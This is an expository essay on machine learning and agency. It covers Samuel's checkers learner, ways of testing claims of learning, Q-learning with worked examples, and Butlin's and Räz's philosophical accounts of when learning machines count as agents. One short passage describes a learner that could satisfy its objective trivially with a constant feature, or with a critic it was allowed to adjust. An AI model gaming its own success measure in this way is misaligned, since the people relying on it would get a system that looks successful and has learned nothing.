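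The program chooses a move by looking ahead, usually at least three moves, and scoring the positions it could reach. The score is a weighted sum of features, such as how many more pieces the program has than its opponent. The program finds the best move by working back from the end of each line of play, assuming that it will always pick the move with the highest score and its opponent the move with the lowest.

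The first method, rote learning, stores positions from earlier games with the scores the program computed for them. If the program looks three moves ahead and finds a stored position whose score came from another three-move search, it has in effect looked six moves ahead. After many games against itself and people, the program had about 53,000 positions on tape. It opened very well and recognised most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and estimated that a significantly better middle game would need at least twenty times as many positions.

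The second method changes the weights in the scoring formula. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features in addition to the piece count, and the program used 16 at a time, replacing those that seemed unimportant. The program played against itself as two opponents, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after each move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. When Alpha had lost three times, the program usually set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case its earlier adjustments had been mistaken.

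To decide which weights to change, Alpha compared its score for a position with the score it calculated a move later by looking ahead. Mitchell's slides give a simplified version of the adjustment:

w ← w + c × f × error

Here w is the weight on a feature, f is the feature's value in the position, the error is the later score minus the earlier one, and c is a small constant that limits the size of each step. Suppose Alpha scored a position at 10, the later score is 30, and Alpha has two kings. If c is 0.01, the weight on kings rises by 0.01 × 2 × 20 = 0.4. Samuel's own procedure set the weights less directly, from a record of how well the sign of each feature's contribution had matched the sign of the error.

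Samuel points out a flaw in this reasoning in a footnote. If the aim is for early scores to agree with later ones, a program could succeed perfectly by using a feature that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, and learn nothing about checkers. Samuel prevented this by fixing the piece-advantage term himself, which he considered part of the instructions that define the task. If he had reversed the term's sign, the program would have improved at giving its pieces away.

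After 28 games, the program was approaching the level of a better-than-average player, though it still couldn't win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel concluded that with 8 or 10 hours of practice, a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program. In his follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he reported that the program had improved greatly but still could not outplay checkers masters.

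### Checking a claim of learning

Samuel's 28 games show why a tester should decide on the task and the measure in advance. The table gives Alpha's results against Beta and Samuel's account of how well the program was playing.

| Games | Alpha won | Alpha lost | Quality of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | Extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | Improving, but still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | "Tricky but beatable", according to fairly good amateurs |
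| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | Approaching better than average |

Alpha played best in the last seven of the 28 games, even though its results against Beta were worst in those games. Beta had been taking over Alpha's weights, so it was improving too, and Samuel expected Alpha to win less often as learning went on. A tester who could choose the measure afterwards could use the same games to claim either progress or decline.

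A more stable measure compares the program's preferences with those of experts. Samuel could switch the learning procedure off and take the program through published games, in which masters had judged the moves to be the best available. He then calculated

C = (L − H) / (L + H)

where L is the number of legal moves that the program rated below the published ones and H is the number it rated above them. A program that rated moves at random would score about 0, and one that always preferred the published move would score 1. The best weights that Samuel chose by hand for the rote-learning tests scored about 0.6, which means that the program preferred the published move to four-fifths of the alternatives. It makes sense to switch learning off during such a test, because otherwise the program would change while the tester was measuring it.

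A tester also has to rule out other causes of improvement. Samuel reported that his program played a fairly interesting game "even without any learning" once he had a larger and faster computer, the IBM 704, and had made many detailed changes to the code. The new version would therefore have played better than an older one even without experience. The two causes are especially easy to confuse in rote learning, which helps mainly by letting the program look further ahead, as a faster computer also does. To separate them, a tester can run the same program on the same computer with an empty memory tape and see how much skill remains without the stored games.

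Changes to the opponent can mislead in the same way. Samuel modified the program and began a second, longer series. Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6 of its first 28 games, compared with 16 wins and 12 losses in the 28 games of the first series. Samuel warned that the figures weren't strictly comparable. He had made it harder for Beta to take over Alpha's weights, and a programming error prevented it from doing so for part of the tests. Alpha may have won more games partly because Beta was weaker.

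### A spam filter and a program that memorises

Improvement from experience can be measured on unseen cases. In an invented example, a spam filter learns from emails that people have labelled as spam or legitimate, and is scored on the percentage of unseen messages it labels correctly. Half of the incoming messages are spam. After 100 labelled examples, the filter is right about 850 of 1,000 unseen messages. After 1,000 examples, it is right about 930 of a fresh 1,000, a gain of 8 percentage points.

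To see whether this gain could be luck, we can compare it with its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary from one pair of samples to another:

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 1000 + 0.93 × 0.07 / 1000) ≈ 0.0139

The gain of 0.08 is nearly six standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of messages. But the second thousand messages might have been systematically easier, perhaps because they arrived in a week of unusually obvious spam. The tester can check this by running the earlier version of the filter on the second thousand. If it still gets about 850 right, the messages were not easier.

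A program could store every labelled message and look for an exact match when a new one arrives, guessing if it finds none. It would get all of its 1,000 examples right but only about 500 of 1,000 new messages. This program has learned perfectly if P is accuracy on old messages, but it has learned nothing if P is accuracy on new ones. Whether it counts as learning therefore depends on the choice of P, which Riddle's course notes call "very important".

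Learning procedures usually work by reducing the average loss on the training data:

L(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

In this formula, h is the program's rule, xᵢ is the i-th of n training messages and yᵢ is its correct label. The loss ℓ is 0 if the program's label is correct and 1 if it is wrong. The memorising program has an average training loss of 0, the lowest possible, while a much more useful filter might have one of 0.05.

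A procedure can calculate this quantity, which is a good reason to use it, but the user wants a low average loss on future messages, and the examples alone can't guarantee that. *Learning Issues* describes two programs that both classify every training example correctly. One assumes that every other case is positive and the other that every other case is negative, so they disagree about every case they haven't seen. If a filter describes each email by whether it contains each of 20 words, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible descriptions, and 1,000 examples cover at most 1,000 of them.

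A program needs an inductive bias to label messages that weren't in its training data. An inductive bias is a set of assumptions that favours some rules over others. The program might assume that messages with many words in common usually deserve the same label. This assumption can't come from the training data, because rules that contradict it may fit the data equally well.

Mitchell's slides describe a learning program that derived 18 rules for predicting emergency Caesarean sections from 9,714 real pregnancy records. One rule identified women with an estimated risk of 0.6. Of the 41 women in the training records who matched the rule, 26 (63 percent) had the operation, as did 12 of 20 (60 percent) in separate test records. The similar rates suggest that the rule captured more than the peculiarities of the training records, although with only 20 test cases, the standard error of the test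 rate is about 11 percentage points.

*Learning Issues* points out that even a good result on unseen cases only approximates the real measure, which is performance on future tasks. A spam filter that did well on last year's messages may do badly once spammers change their wording.

### The database objection

Mitchell's definition includes things that few people would call learning. Riddle's notes on Mitchell's chapter give the example of a database whose users can update its entries. The task T is answering queries, the performance measure P is the proportion of correct answers, and the experience E is the updates. When a clerk enters a customer's new address, the database gets better at answering questions about that customer, so by this definition it has learned.

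Nilsson (1998), in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, accepts this result for his own definition, under which a machine learns when it changes its structure, program or data in a way that improves its expected future performance. He remarks that adding a record to a database is "not necessarily better understood for being called learning", but he feels quite justified in saying that a speech recogniser has learned if it improves after hearing several samples of someone's voice. This is like Russell and Norvig's remark that calling a calculator an agent is possible but gains us little. Nilsson's remark does not explain why the word is useful for the recogniser and not for the database.

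Generalisation seems to best explain the difference between the database and the recogniser. The database answers better only where somebody has entered the answer, while the recogniser can improve on sentences the speaker has never said to it. Herbert Simon's 1983 definition, quoted by Maclin in *Machine Learning*, covers improvement at "the same task or tasks drawn from the same population". The database qualifies by improving at the same task. If we require improvement on new tasks from the same population, neither the database nor the program that memorises emails qualifies.

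This stricter definition still depends on how the tester describes the task. Samuel's rote learning only stored positions, so it didn't improve the program's scores for positions unlike those on the tape. But if the task is playing whole games, the rote learning did generalise, because stored positions could turn up in the look-ahead during a game the program had never played. This seems right, since the memory helped with decisions that nobody had entered into it.

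Some trivial systems can meet a requirement to generalise. The vacuum cleaner without a location sensor wastes at most one move before its stored bit matches its location, and after that it does better even if dirt appears in a new pattern. The robot and Samuel's program could both be described as updating a stored state while their rules stay the same, since Samuel's weights were also stored numbers that a fixed procedure updated. The difference between remembering and learning may therefore be one of degree, depending on how much the stored information changes a system's later behaviour and how long the change lasts.

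The philosopher D. W. Hamlyn sets a much stricter condition. *Is Machine Learning Real Learning?* explains that, for him, learning must involve acquiring knowledge through experience, and the resulting changes in behaviour must come from that knowledge. He therefore denies that conditioning is a form of learning, though the article takes this to apply only to people. On Hamlyn's view, we can't decide whether the spam filter learns until we know whether its stored numbers amount to knowledge. That question may be worth asking, but it is harder to answer than our original question.

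One could also drop the requirement of improvement. *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)* reports that Barron and colleagues collected 58 definitions of learning, and biologists and psychologists often have to describe changes for the worse. *Learning*, which seeks a single definition for all disciplines, proposes that a system learns when it processes information from its environment and its properties change in a way that alters how it can behave and react. This definition covers animals, machines and groups, and it excludes growing up to the extent that this doesn't depend on such information. It also covers a tennis player who picks up a bad grip from a friend, whom Mitchell's definition excludes unless we find some measure by which the bad grip is an improvement. But it also covers the database excluded earlier. Improvement on new cases is a more useful requirement for judging machines,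 because a tester can check it by counting errors.

### The four parts of a learning agent

Russell and Norvig's design for a learning agent, in the later edition of *Intelligent Agents*, separates the part that acts from the parts that improve it. The performance element, which is the entire agent in the simpler designs, takes in percepts and chooses actions. The learning element changes the performance element, relying on a critic that judges the agent's performance against a fixed standard. A problem generator suggests actions that may be worse in the short run but could provide useful experience.

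In their example, an automated taxi's performance element makes a quick left turn across three lanes of traffic. The critic detects other drivers swearing, and the learning element adds a rule against such turns. The problem generator might suggest trying the brakes on different road surfaces. Without it, the taxi would keep doing whatever seems best given what it already knows and might never discover anything better.

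The critic is necessary because percepts alone don't show whether the agent is doing well. A chess program may perceive that it has checkmated its opponent, but it needs a standard by which checkmate counts as good. Russell and Norvig insist that this standard should be fixed and thought of as outside the agent, so that the agent can't adjust it to suit its own behaviour. Samuel's worry about counting squares shows what could otherwise go wrong, since the program would be judging its scores by more of its own scores. Some learning doesn't need such a standard. The taxi can learn how quickly it slows on a wet road by comparing its predictions with what happens.

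Russell and Norvig trace the design back at least as far as Samuel's program. The table shows one way to match the parts to that program and to the spam filter.

| Part | Samuel's second method | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Performance element | Looking ahead and scoring positions | The current rule for labelling messages |
| Learning element | The procedure that changes weights and features | The procedure that reduces the training loss |
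| Critic | Comparison of earlier and later scores, with the piece-advantage term fixed | Comparison with the labels that people supplied |
| Problem generator | Little; Samuel varied the opening moves himself | None |

The problem generator is the part most closely connected with acting, because it chooses actions for what the agent will learn from them. The spam filter lacks one, since other people decide which examples it receives. *Learning Issues* describes active learning, in which the learner works out which examples would be most useful and acts to collect them. A filter could do this by asking its user to label the messages it finds hardest to classify. These requests would affect its later inputs, although the labels it gives to other messages still might not.

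### The argument from autonomy from design

Russell and Norvig connect learning with agency because a system without autonomy from its design can't cope when its built-in assumptions are wrong, as with the dung beetle. The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* adds the female sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check that all is well, and then drags the caterpillar inside. If someone moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks the burrow again. She will repeat this dozens of times because she can't learn that her plan is failing. A system that learns can correct its built-in assumptions, and with enough experience its behaviour can become "effectively independent of its prior knowledge".

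Russell and Norvig use this to argue that a *rational* agent should learn, not that a system has to learn in order to be an agent. But it also suggests that learning may matter to agency. One complaint about the thermostat is that its rule belongs to its designer. A learner's rule comes partly from its own experience, so its behavior seems more its own. Samuel's program is a good example, because it learned to play better than he did, so he couldn't simply have given it his own skill.

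This answer to the complaint is reasonable but limited. Samuel still chose the list of features, defined success and wrote the procedure that changed the weights. More generally, every learner needs an inductive bias that its data can't provide, so some of its behaviour will depend on its design. The spam filter also learns from other people's judgements, so its rule might depend very little on the programmer but almost entirely on the people who labelled the messages.

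The argument also concerns where a rule comes from, but a rule learned from experience need not be a rule for acting. Nilsson gives fitting a curve to a few points as a simple example of supervised learning, which is learning from examples that come with the correct output. Suppose a computer fits a straight line to the sizes and prices of sold houses. With more sales, the line usually predicts new prices better, so it meets Mitchell's definition and also the stricter one that requires generalisation. The slope comes from the data, so nobody needs to know it in advance. Yet few people would say that the line does anything. Conversely, the sphex wasp seems to be doing something when she drags her caterpillar back for the thirtieth time, even though she has learned nothing from the earlier attempts.

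### Learning without acting on an environment

None of the three parts of Mitchell's definition requires a system to act on an environment. Experience can be a fixed list of examples, the task can be producing labels, and the measure can be the proportion of labels that are correct. The image classifier meets this definition if we include its training procedure. In *Twelve Key Ideas In Machine Learning*, Domingos distinguishes the learner, which takes in examples and produces a classifier, from the classifier, which labels new cases. If we draw the system's boundary around only the finished program, the classifier is the result of learning but no longer learns.

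Russell and Norvig's broad definition still counts the classifier as an agent. Their 1995 chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, describes a similar system for satellite images, whose action is to print a categorisation of the scene. The classifier also uses its percepts to select among outputs, but it runs in an open loop, so it is an agent only in the broad textbook sense. Including the training procedure makes the classifier a learner too, but doesn't close the loop, because the label it gives one picture during training doesn't affect the next picture or its correct label.

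A spam filter in everyday use can determine which examples it learns from. Suppose it keeps learning from its user's corrections, and the user never opens the junk folder. If the filter wrongly sends a friend's message there, nobody will correct the mistake. This filter has a closed loop and it learns, but its training procedure treats each correction as just another labelled example. Nothing in that procedure would lead the filter to let a doubtful message through to find out whether the user considers it spam.

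## Learning from the consequences of action

Letting a doubtful message through might annoy a spam filter's user today but improve the filtering next month. Reinforcement learning, which the game player uses, is designed to make such trade-offs, but supervised learning cannot make them because it corrects each output separately. The philosopher Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that this difference determines which learning machines are agents.

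### The reinforcement-learning loop

A reinforcement learner interacts with its environment in steps. At each step it receives the current state of the environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and the next state. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for every combination of state and action, and the reward function gives the reward. The learner usually starts without knowing either function, and has to find a policy that earns as much total reward as possible.

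Butlin points out two ways in which reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning. First, a reward only scores the action the program took, whereas a correct label would show which action was best. Second, an image classifier's outputs don't affect its later inputs, even during training, while a game-playing program's move helps determine the next screen. The best move may therefore earn no reward itself but lead to a state where more reward is available.

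Delayed rewards make it hard to assign credit to individual actions. If a chess program receives a reward only when it wins, the move that won the game may have come thirty moves earlier.

### Q-learning in a world of two states

Q-learning deals with this problem by keeping an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if the program takes action a in state s and then chooses as well as it can. After each action, the program adjusts the estimate:

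Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

R is the reward it just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves each time. The expression in square brackets, called the temporal difference error, is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one that includes the latest reward. Samuel's checkers program similarly compared its score for a position with a later score.

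Suppose that a game starts in state s1. The program can stop, which pays 1 and ends the game, or go on, which pays nothing and leads to s2. The only action in s2 is to take a prize of 10, which also ends the game. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and start every estimate at 0. The first time the program goes on, the two updates are

going on: 0 + 0.5(0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0

taking the prize: 0 + 0.5(10 − 0) = 5

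The program has found the prize, but its estimate for going on hasn't changed, because s2 still looked worthless when it arrived there. The second time, s2 no longer looks worthless:

going on: 0 + 0.5(0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25

The estimate for stopping can never rise above 1, so the program now chooses to go on. The true value of going on is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the program's estimate for going on approaches that value with practice.

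| Times the program has gone on | Estimate for going on | Estimate for taking the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| 10 | 8.90 | 9.99 |

Credit for the prize moves back one action per game, so a prize at the end of a chain of fifty actions would first affect the estimate for the opening move in the fiftieth game.

A learner with γ = 0 would count only immediate reward. Its estimate for going on would stay at 0 however often it reached the prize, so it would keep taking the 1. A learner with γ = 0.9 can also get stuck. After it tries each route once, its estimates are 0.5 for stopping and 0 for going on, and if it always picked the higher estimate, it would never go on again. Programmers usually prevent this by making the program choose at random now and then, which serves the same purpose as the problem generator in Russell and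 Norvig's learning agent.

Butlin's main example of a reinforcement learner is DQN ("Deep Q-Network"), a system that reached human-level performance on Atari video games in 2015. Its input is the pixels on the screen, its actions are those of a human player with a joystick, and its reward is the game score. There are too many possible screens to keep a separate estimate for each, so DQN uses a neural network to calculate the estimates. It has to learn each game separately, and it loses the ability to play one game when it is trained on another.

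### Dretske's theory and the image classifier

Butlin starts from a theory of minimal agency by the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that an action is behaviour that thought controls. Dretske meant "thought" in an undemanding sense. For a type of output B to be an action, he required that

- some internal state R of the system is correlated with a feature E of its environment
- the system learns to produce B when it is in state R
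- it learns this partly because R is correlated with E.

In Butlin's illustration, a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view, and the bird learns to peck when that state occurs. It would not have learned this if the state had not been correlated with red pellets, because pecking would not have brought food. So what the state indicates helps explain why the bird pecks. Dretske concluded that the state has become a kind of belief that there is a red pellet ahead, and that the bird acts on this belief.

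The thermostat fails because its manufacturer connected the temperature reading to the heater. Dretske also discussed the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. The plant must have some internal state that correlates with the season and causes the change, but it didn't learn to change colour.

Butlin objects that the theory would make some image classifiers agents. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, was trained on labelled pictures to estimate the probability that a new picture belongs to each of 1,000 categories. Pictures of pandas produce a characteristic pattern of activity inside the network, and this pattern causes it to give "panda" a high probability. Training preserved the connection between the pattern and this output because the pattern was correlated with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, just as the bird does.

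Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything. It has the function of classifying pictures, but having a function isn't enough for agency, since a heart has the function of pumping blood and is not an agent. A defender of Dretske could accept that AlexNet is an agent, so the objection needs an argument beyond the intuition that it isn't one. Butlin tries to give one by identifying what the bird has that AlexNet lacks.

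### The instrumental view

An output has instrumental value if it is worth producing for what it makes possible later, as going on is in the two-state game. According to Butlin's instrumental view, an entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

- It selects some of its outputs according to its inputs, and does so as the result of a process that includes learning.
- That process is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about which inputs follow which outputs influences the process, and the function of the process is to promote a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction with an environment.

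The two conditions have to be connected. An agent has to produce its outputs because it learned, or worked out from what it learned, that they contribute to success over an episode. A robot programmed to take the shortest path through a maze makes moves that are useful later, but it didn't learn them, while AlexNet learned its outputs, but they serve no later purpose. The table gives the resulting verdicts.

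| System | How it comes to select its outputs | Agent? |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Learns from labelled pictures | No |
| DQN | Learns by Q-learning | Yes |
| R-Max | Learns a model of the environment and looks ahead | Yes |
| Monte Carlo control | Averages the total reward that followed each action | Yes |
| Planner with a supplied model | Looks ahead using its programmer's model | No |
| Bandit learner | Learns which of several levers pays best | Generally no |
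| Reinforcement learner frozen after training | Follows a policy that it learned earlier | Yes |
| Supervised copy of a reinforcement learner | Learns from examples of the other system's choices | No |

AlexNet doesn't learn from the consequences of its actions, because its labels don't affect its later inputs and its training procedure couldn't use such effects even if they did. The second problem can remain when a motor turns a classifier's camera towards whatever it labels "cat". The labels then affect later inputs, but if the training procedure still only compares each label with the correct one, the classifier can't learn to output "cat" to get a better view.

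R-Max, an algorithm from 2002, uses experience to build one table of which state follows each action and another of the rewards. It then calculates the total reward for every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and begins the best one. In the two-state game, it would choose to go on once its tables included both routes, provided it looked at least two steps ahead. Q-learning gets the same result by passing credit for a reward back through the actions that led to it.

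Monte Carlo control, which works only when episodes end, uses less information than either of these. It follows a policy many times, records the total reward that came after each action in each state, and then switches to the actions with the highest averages. In the two-state game, the recorded total would be 1 for stopping and 10 for going on (9 with the discount). The method would not need to record that going on leads to s2. Butlin still counts it as sensitive to instrumental value, because the state an action leads to affects the total.

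This makes it harder to exclude bandit learners. In a bandit problem, the learner chooses between several levers with different average payouts, like those of slot machines. Pulling a lever doesn't change the situation, so the learner can't gain by setting up a later choice. But if every episode consists of one action, Monte Carlo control is a bandit learner, because it averages the rewards for each lever and picks the one with the highest average. The same program would then be an agent after learning a game with many moves, but not after learning a slot machine. Butlin can accept this, since he says his claims are about particular implementations, not algorithms. A tester would need to know what the program was trained on as well as how it learns.

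### Systems that have stopped learning

Engineers often train a program by reinforcement learning and then freeze its policy. If an agent is anything capable of learning in the right way, the program was an agent before training began and stopped being one when its policy was frozen. Butlin sees some attraction in this view but prefers to define agents as things that perform actions, and actions as outputs with the right kind of history. On his account, DQN's random joystick movements at the start of training are not actions. DQN becomes an agent gradually, as what it has learned explains more of what it does, and it remains one after it stops learning.

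He gives two reasons for starting from actions. Agents are interesting because they can act, and a theory of agency has to distinguish actions from an agent's other outputs anyway. A history can also provide a standard of success, as it does for a heart. According to a widely held theory in the philosophy of biology, the heart's function is to pump because hearts persisted through pumping, so a heart that doesn't pump is malfunctioning.

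Persisting because of its effects isn't enough to give something a function. In a well-known counterexample, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin relies on the narrower claim that natural selection and learning from feedback both create functions. He adds that learning also creates a goal when the learner uses information about what followed its outputs to make a certain kind of feedback more likely across an episode. Both AlexNet and DQN have parts with functions, but only DQN as a whole has a goal, which is to get a high score.

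The causal test in *Discovering Agents* counts the game player as an agent only if we include the part that learns. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) treats frozen systems differently. It defines agents as systems whose actions and goals are always influenced by their accessible history, their adaptive repertoire and their environment. A frozen DQN would probably fail this definition, since its repertoire no longer adapts. Abel and colleagues would presumably see a disagreement about what counts as adaptation, which on their account the observer has to choose. But the two definitions also suit different questions. The fact that learning is off matters to someone asking whether a machine will cope when its surroundings change, while someone asking why it moves the joystick to the left needs to look at how it learned.

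### The copy and Swampman

A policy links states to actions, so an engineer can record a reinforcement learner's choices and use them as labelled examples to train another network. Some people conclude that agency can't require reinforcement learning, since supervised learning can reproduce any reinforcement learner's behaviour. Butlin replies that the copy is not an agent, however well it performs.

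Butlin's argument is about why each system does what it does. In the two-state game, the original goes on because its learning responded to the prize. The copy goes on because "go on" was the label for s1 in its training data. If the engineer had changed the label to "stop", the copy would have learned to stop, and no prize would have corrected it. The prize helps explain the label, since it explains the original's choice. But the copy's own learning procedure was not sensitive to the prize, so Butlin says that describing its outputs as instrumentally valuable is "merely an interpretative gloss".

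A copy usually differs from the original somewhere, because the recorded choices don't cover every state. But suppose training happened to produce an identical network, and the engineers then froze both. The two systems would now respond identically to every possible screen, by the same internal steps, and Butlin is committed to saying that one acts and the other doesn't.

Philosophers have discussed a more extreme case, Swampman, a perfect replica of an adult human that comes into existence by chance in a swamp. He would walk and talk like the original but would have no history of learning. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent, and thinks this is the correct verdict. Presumably Swampman would become one as he learned from the consequences of his actions.

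It seems strange to deny that Swampman is doing something when he climbs out of the swamp. One way to avoid denying it is to define action by its immediate causes, such as reasoning at the time. Butlin objects that this would make it hard to distinguish DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. This is a problem only for people who are already confident that a trained DQN is an agent. Others could say that neither network acts, or that both respond in a fixed way and differ only in how they came to do so.

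The history view explains goals more convincingly than it explains activity. If the two identical networks both lose a game, the original has, in a clear sense, failed at what its learning was for, while it is less clear what the copy has failed at. But this difference would not help anyone predict what either network will do. In *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), Wong leaves the general question open, noting that an exact duplicate of a system's present structure might not have the same function, since on some biological views function depends on causal history.

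Butlin's later wording still emphasises how a system changes. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides that summarises his more recent work, a system is sensitive to instrumental value if it modifies itself in response to information about goals, in ways that make it more likely to serve them over several steps. This excludes a program that plays better after a random fault in its memory. That case is much easier than Swampman because the fault could just as well have made the program play worse.

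### Why evolution and design might be enough

Dennett challenged Dretske's requirement of learning in 1991. If an internal state causes suitable behaviour because it is correlated with something in the environment, he asked, why should it matter whether learning, evolution or a designer made the connection?

Butlin mentions two replies to doubts about whether agents must be able to learn. The first is that without this requirement, thermostats and plants like the scarlet gilia would be agents, which he finds unappealing. He calls this reply simple but unsatisfying, and it does little to persuade someone who thinks that the thermostat is an agent. The second is that agents need autonomy from their design. He admits that this doesn't fully justify the learning requirement, but he grants the requirement to Dretske to concentrate on AlexNet. His case for the instrumental view therefore assumes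 that agency requires learning and argues about which kind.

Evolution is the harder of Dennett's alternatives to exclude. Butlin compares natural selection with learning in some detail. In both, an environment provides inputs, something responds with outputs, and feedback determines which features survive. His introduction says that having a goal requires a particular kind of history of learning or selection, although the instrumental view is defined only in terms of learning.

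Bacteria that swim towards food had ancestors that left more descendants because swimming took them to places where they could eat later. Swimming was therefore selected for what it made possible. Natural selection depended only on the eventual number of descendants, with no record of where each cell went. But Monte Carlo control also uses only the total reward that follows an action, with no information about where the action led. If Monte Carlo control is sensitive to instrumental value, natural selection seems to be too.

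One could answer that selection changes a population, whereas learning changes the individual that acts, so no bacterium got its rule from its own experience. But suppose a technician loads DQN's trained network onto a second computer and switches off its learning. The second machine has no experience of its own either. If it inherits agency with the network, it's not obvious why a bacterium can't inherit agency with its genes. If it doesn't, an ordinary backup of an agent isn't an agent. Butlin leaves biological cases to later work, and says it would count in his favour if most animals turned out to be agents and most other organisms did not.

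### A planner that has never learned

A planner in this sense receives a model of its environment from its programmer and uses it to find the best policy. In the two-state game, the programmer would specify that going on leads to s2 and that s2 gives a reward of 10. The planner would go on in its first game because doing so leads to that reward. Butlin argues that the planner doesn't learn and so isn't an agent, and adds that planners have little autonomy.

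This is partly true, because if somebody removed the prize without changing the model, the planner would keep going to s2 forever and finding nothing, like the sphex wasp with her caterpillar. A program that kept updating its tables would detect the change. But although the programmer supplies the planner's facts, the planner works out its own choice, and the programmer need not know what that choice will be. Similarly, someone can write down the rules of chess in a few pages without knowing which move a program will find by searching.

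Under many theories of agency, the planner would count as more of an agent than DQN. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) uses a definition meant to capture deliberation with a model, on the grounds that philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers regard this as a hallmark of genuine agency. The paper mentions Russell and Norvig's learning agent but sets learning aside. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) propose a minimal notion of agency in which action is grounded in beliefs and desires, follows coherently from a model of the world, and is causally traceable. The planner has a model and a record of what is worth having. DQN has only estimates of how good each action is, with no explicit form of either.

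The planner would also pass a version of the devaluation test for goal-directed control. If its programmer changed the value of the prize in the model from 10 to 0, it would stop pursuing the prize in the next game. It would be odd if a machine had this more demanding kind of control over its behaviour but lacked even minimal agency. So the planner is a more serious problem for the instrumental view than Swampman, partly because planners exist. The view would be easier to defend as an account of one way to become an agent than as a condition that every agent must meet.

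### Acting for reasons

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) allows for several forms of agency. He argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for the minimal form, and that those that search forward through a model of their environment can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

A devaluation test in the two-state game shows what a model adds. A Q-learner and a model-based learner both practise until they have learned that going on is worth 9. The experimenter then removes the prize and starts each of them in s2 until it has learned that s2 now gives no reward. Back in s1, the model-based learner uses its model to predict that going on leads to a worthless state, so it stops. The Q-learner goes on because its stored value for doing so is still 9. That value halves with each game, to 4.5, 2.25, 1.125 and then 0.56,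 and the Q-learner prefers to stop only after these four unrewarded games.

Like a rat under goal-directed control, the model-based learner stored the outcome of going on separately from the value of that outcome. Together these look like a reason for going on, and they affected the choice as a reason should, since changing either would have changed the choice. The Q-learner stored only an overall value for going on, without the outcome that value was based on.

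This is a modest sense of "reason". As Wong explains, most philosophers of action have followed Elizabeth Anscombe in holding that an action is intentional only if the agent can answer the question "Why?" from its own point of view. R-Max can't answer questions. It also can't assess whether a high score is worth having, because its reward comes from outside and it has no means of evaluating that reward. But a rat can't answer questions either, and the devaluation experiments give fairly good grounds for saying that some rats press a lever because of the food.

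In *Representation and Agency*, Shea suggests a different mark of an agent, arguing that agents characteristically have mechanisms for making their representations coherent. Q-learning arguably has a simple one. After the first game in the worked example, the program valued s2 at 5 and the action leading to it at 0, and its next update reduced that mismatch. If this counts as a coherence mechanism, model-free learners may have more in common with reasoners than the contrast with R-Max suggests.

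### Projective Simulation and control

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, tries to justify the learning requirement that Butlin adopts from Dretske. He argues that an agent must control its actions, that control requires the mechanism behind them to be the agent's own, and that a mechanism becomes the agent's own through learning. His notion of agency is thin and doesn't require consciousness, intentions or reasons.

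His example is Projective Simulation, a learning model that Hans Briegel and Gemma De las Cuevas introduced in 2012. *How a Minimal Learning Agent can Infer the Existence of Unobserved Variables* describes the model's purpose as giving a concrete example of a deliberating agent, one that makes its own decisions in the sense that nobody programmed it to take particular actions in given circumstances. The model is a network of nodes. A percept activates one node, and activity then passes at random from node to node, with stronger links more likely to be followed. The node where the activity ends determines the output.

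In the simplest test, the invasion game, an attacker shows an arrow and then moves one place to the left or right. The defender has to move the same way to block it, but starts without any connection between arrows and moves. Each arrow has a link of weight 1 to each move, and the probability of a move is its share of the total weight. If the defender sees a right arrow, moves right and blocks the attack, the weight of that link rises by 1. The probability of moving right the next time it sees that arrow is then

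2 / (2 + 1) = ⅔

and after eight successful blocks it is 9/10.

Räz compares this learning defender with two others, one that has the correct moves wired in and never fails, and one that always moves at random and blocks half the attacks. The designers are responsible for everything the wired defender does, and only chance explains the random one's moves. At first, the learning defender's moves are also explained by design and chance, because its designers set its probabilities and a random number generator picks each move. But after training, its probabilities are neither the designers' choice nor an accident. Räz concludes that they are up to the defender, and that its later outputs are very rudimentary actions.

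In one simulation, the arrows reverse their meaning after 250 rounds. The wired defender would then fail every time. A learner can recover, but a well-trained one recovers slowly. If it has earned 100 rewards for moving right at a right arrow, its weights for moving right and left are 101 and 1, so it makes the newly correct move only about 1 percent of the time. Versions of the model that gradually forget old rewards do slightly worse before the change but recover faster after it.

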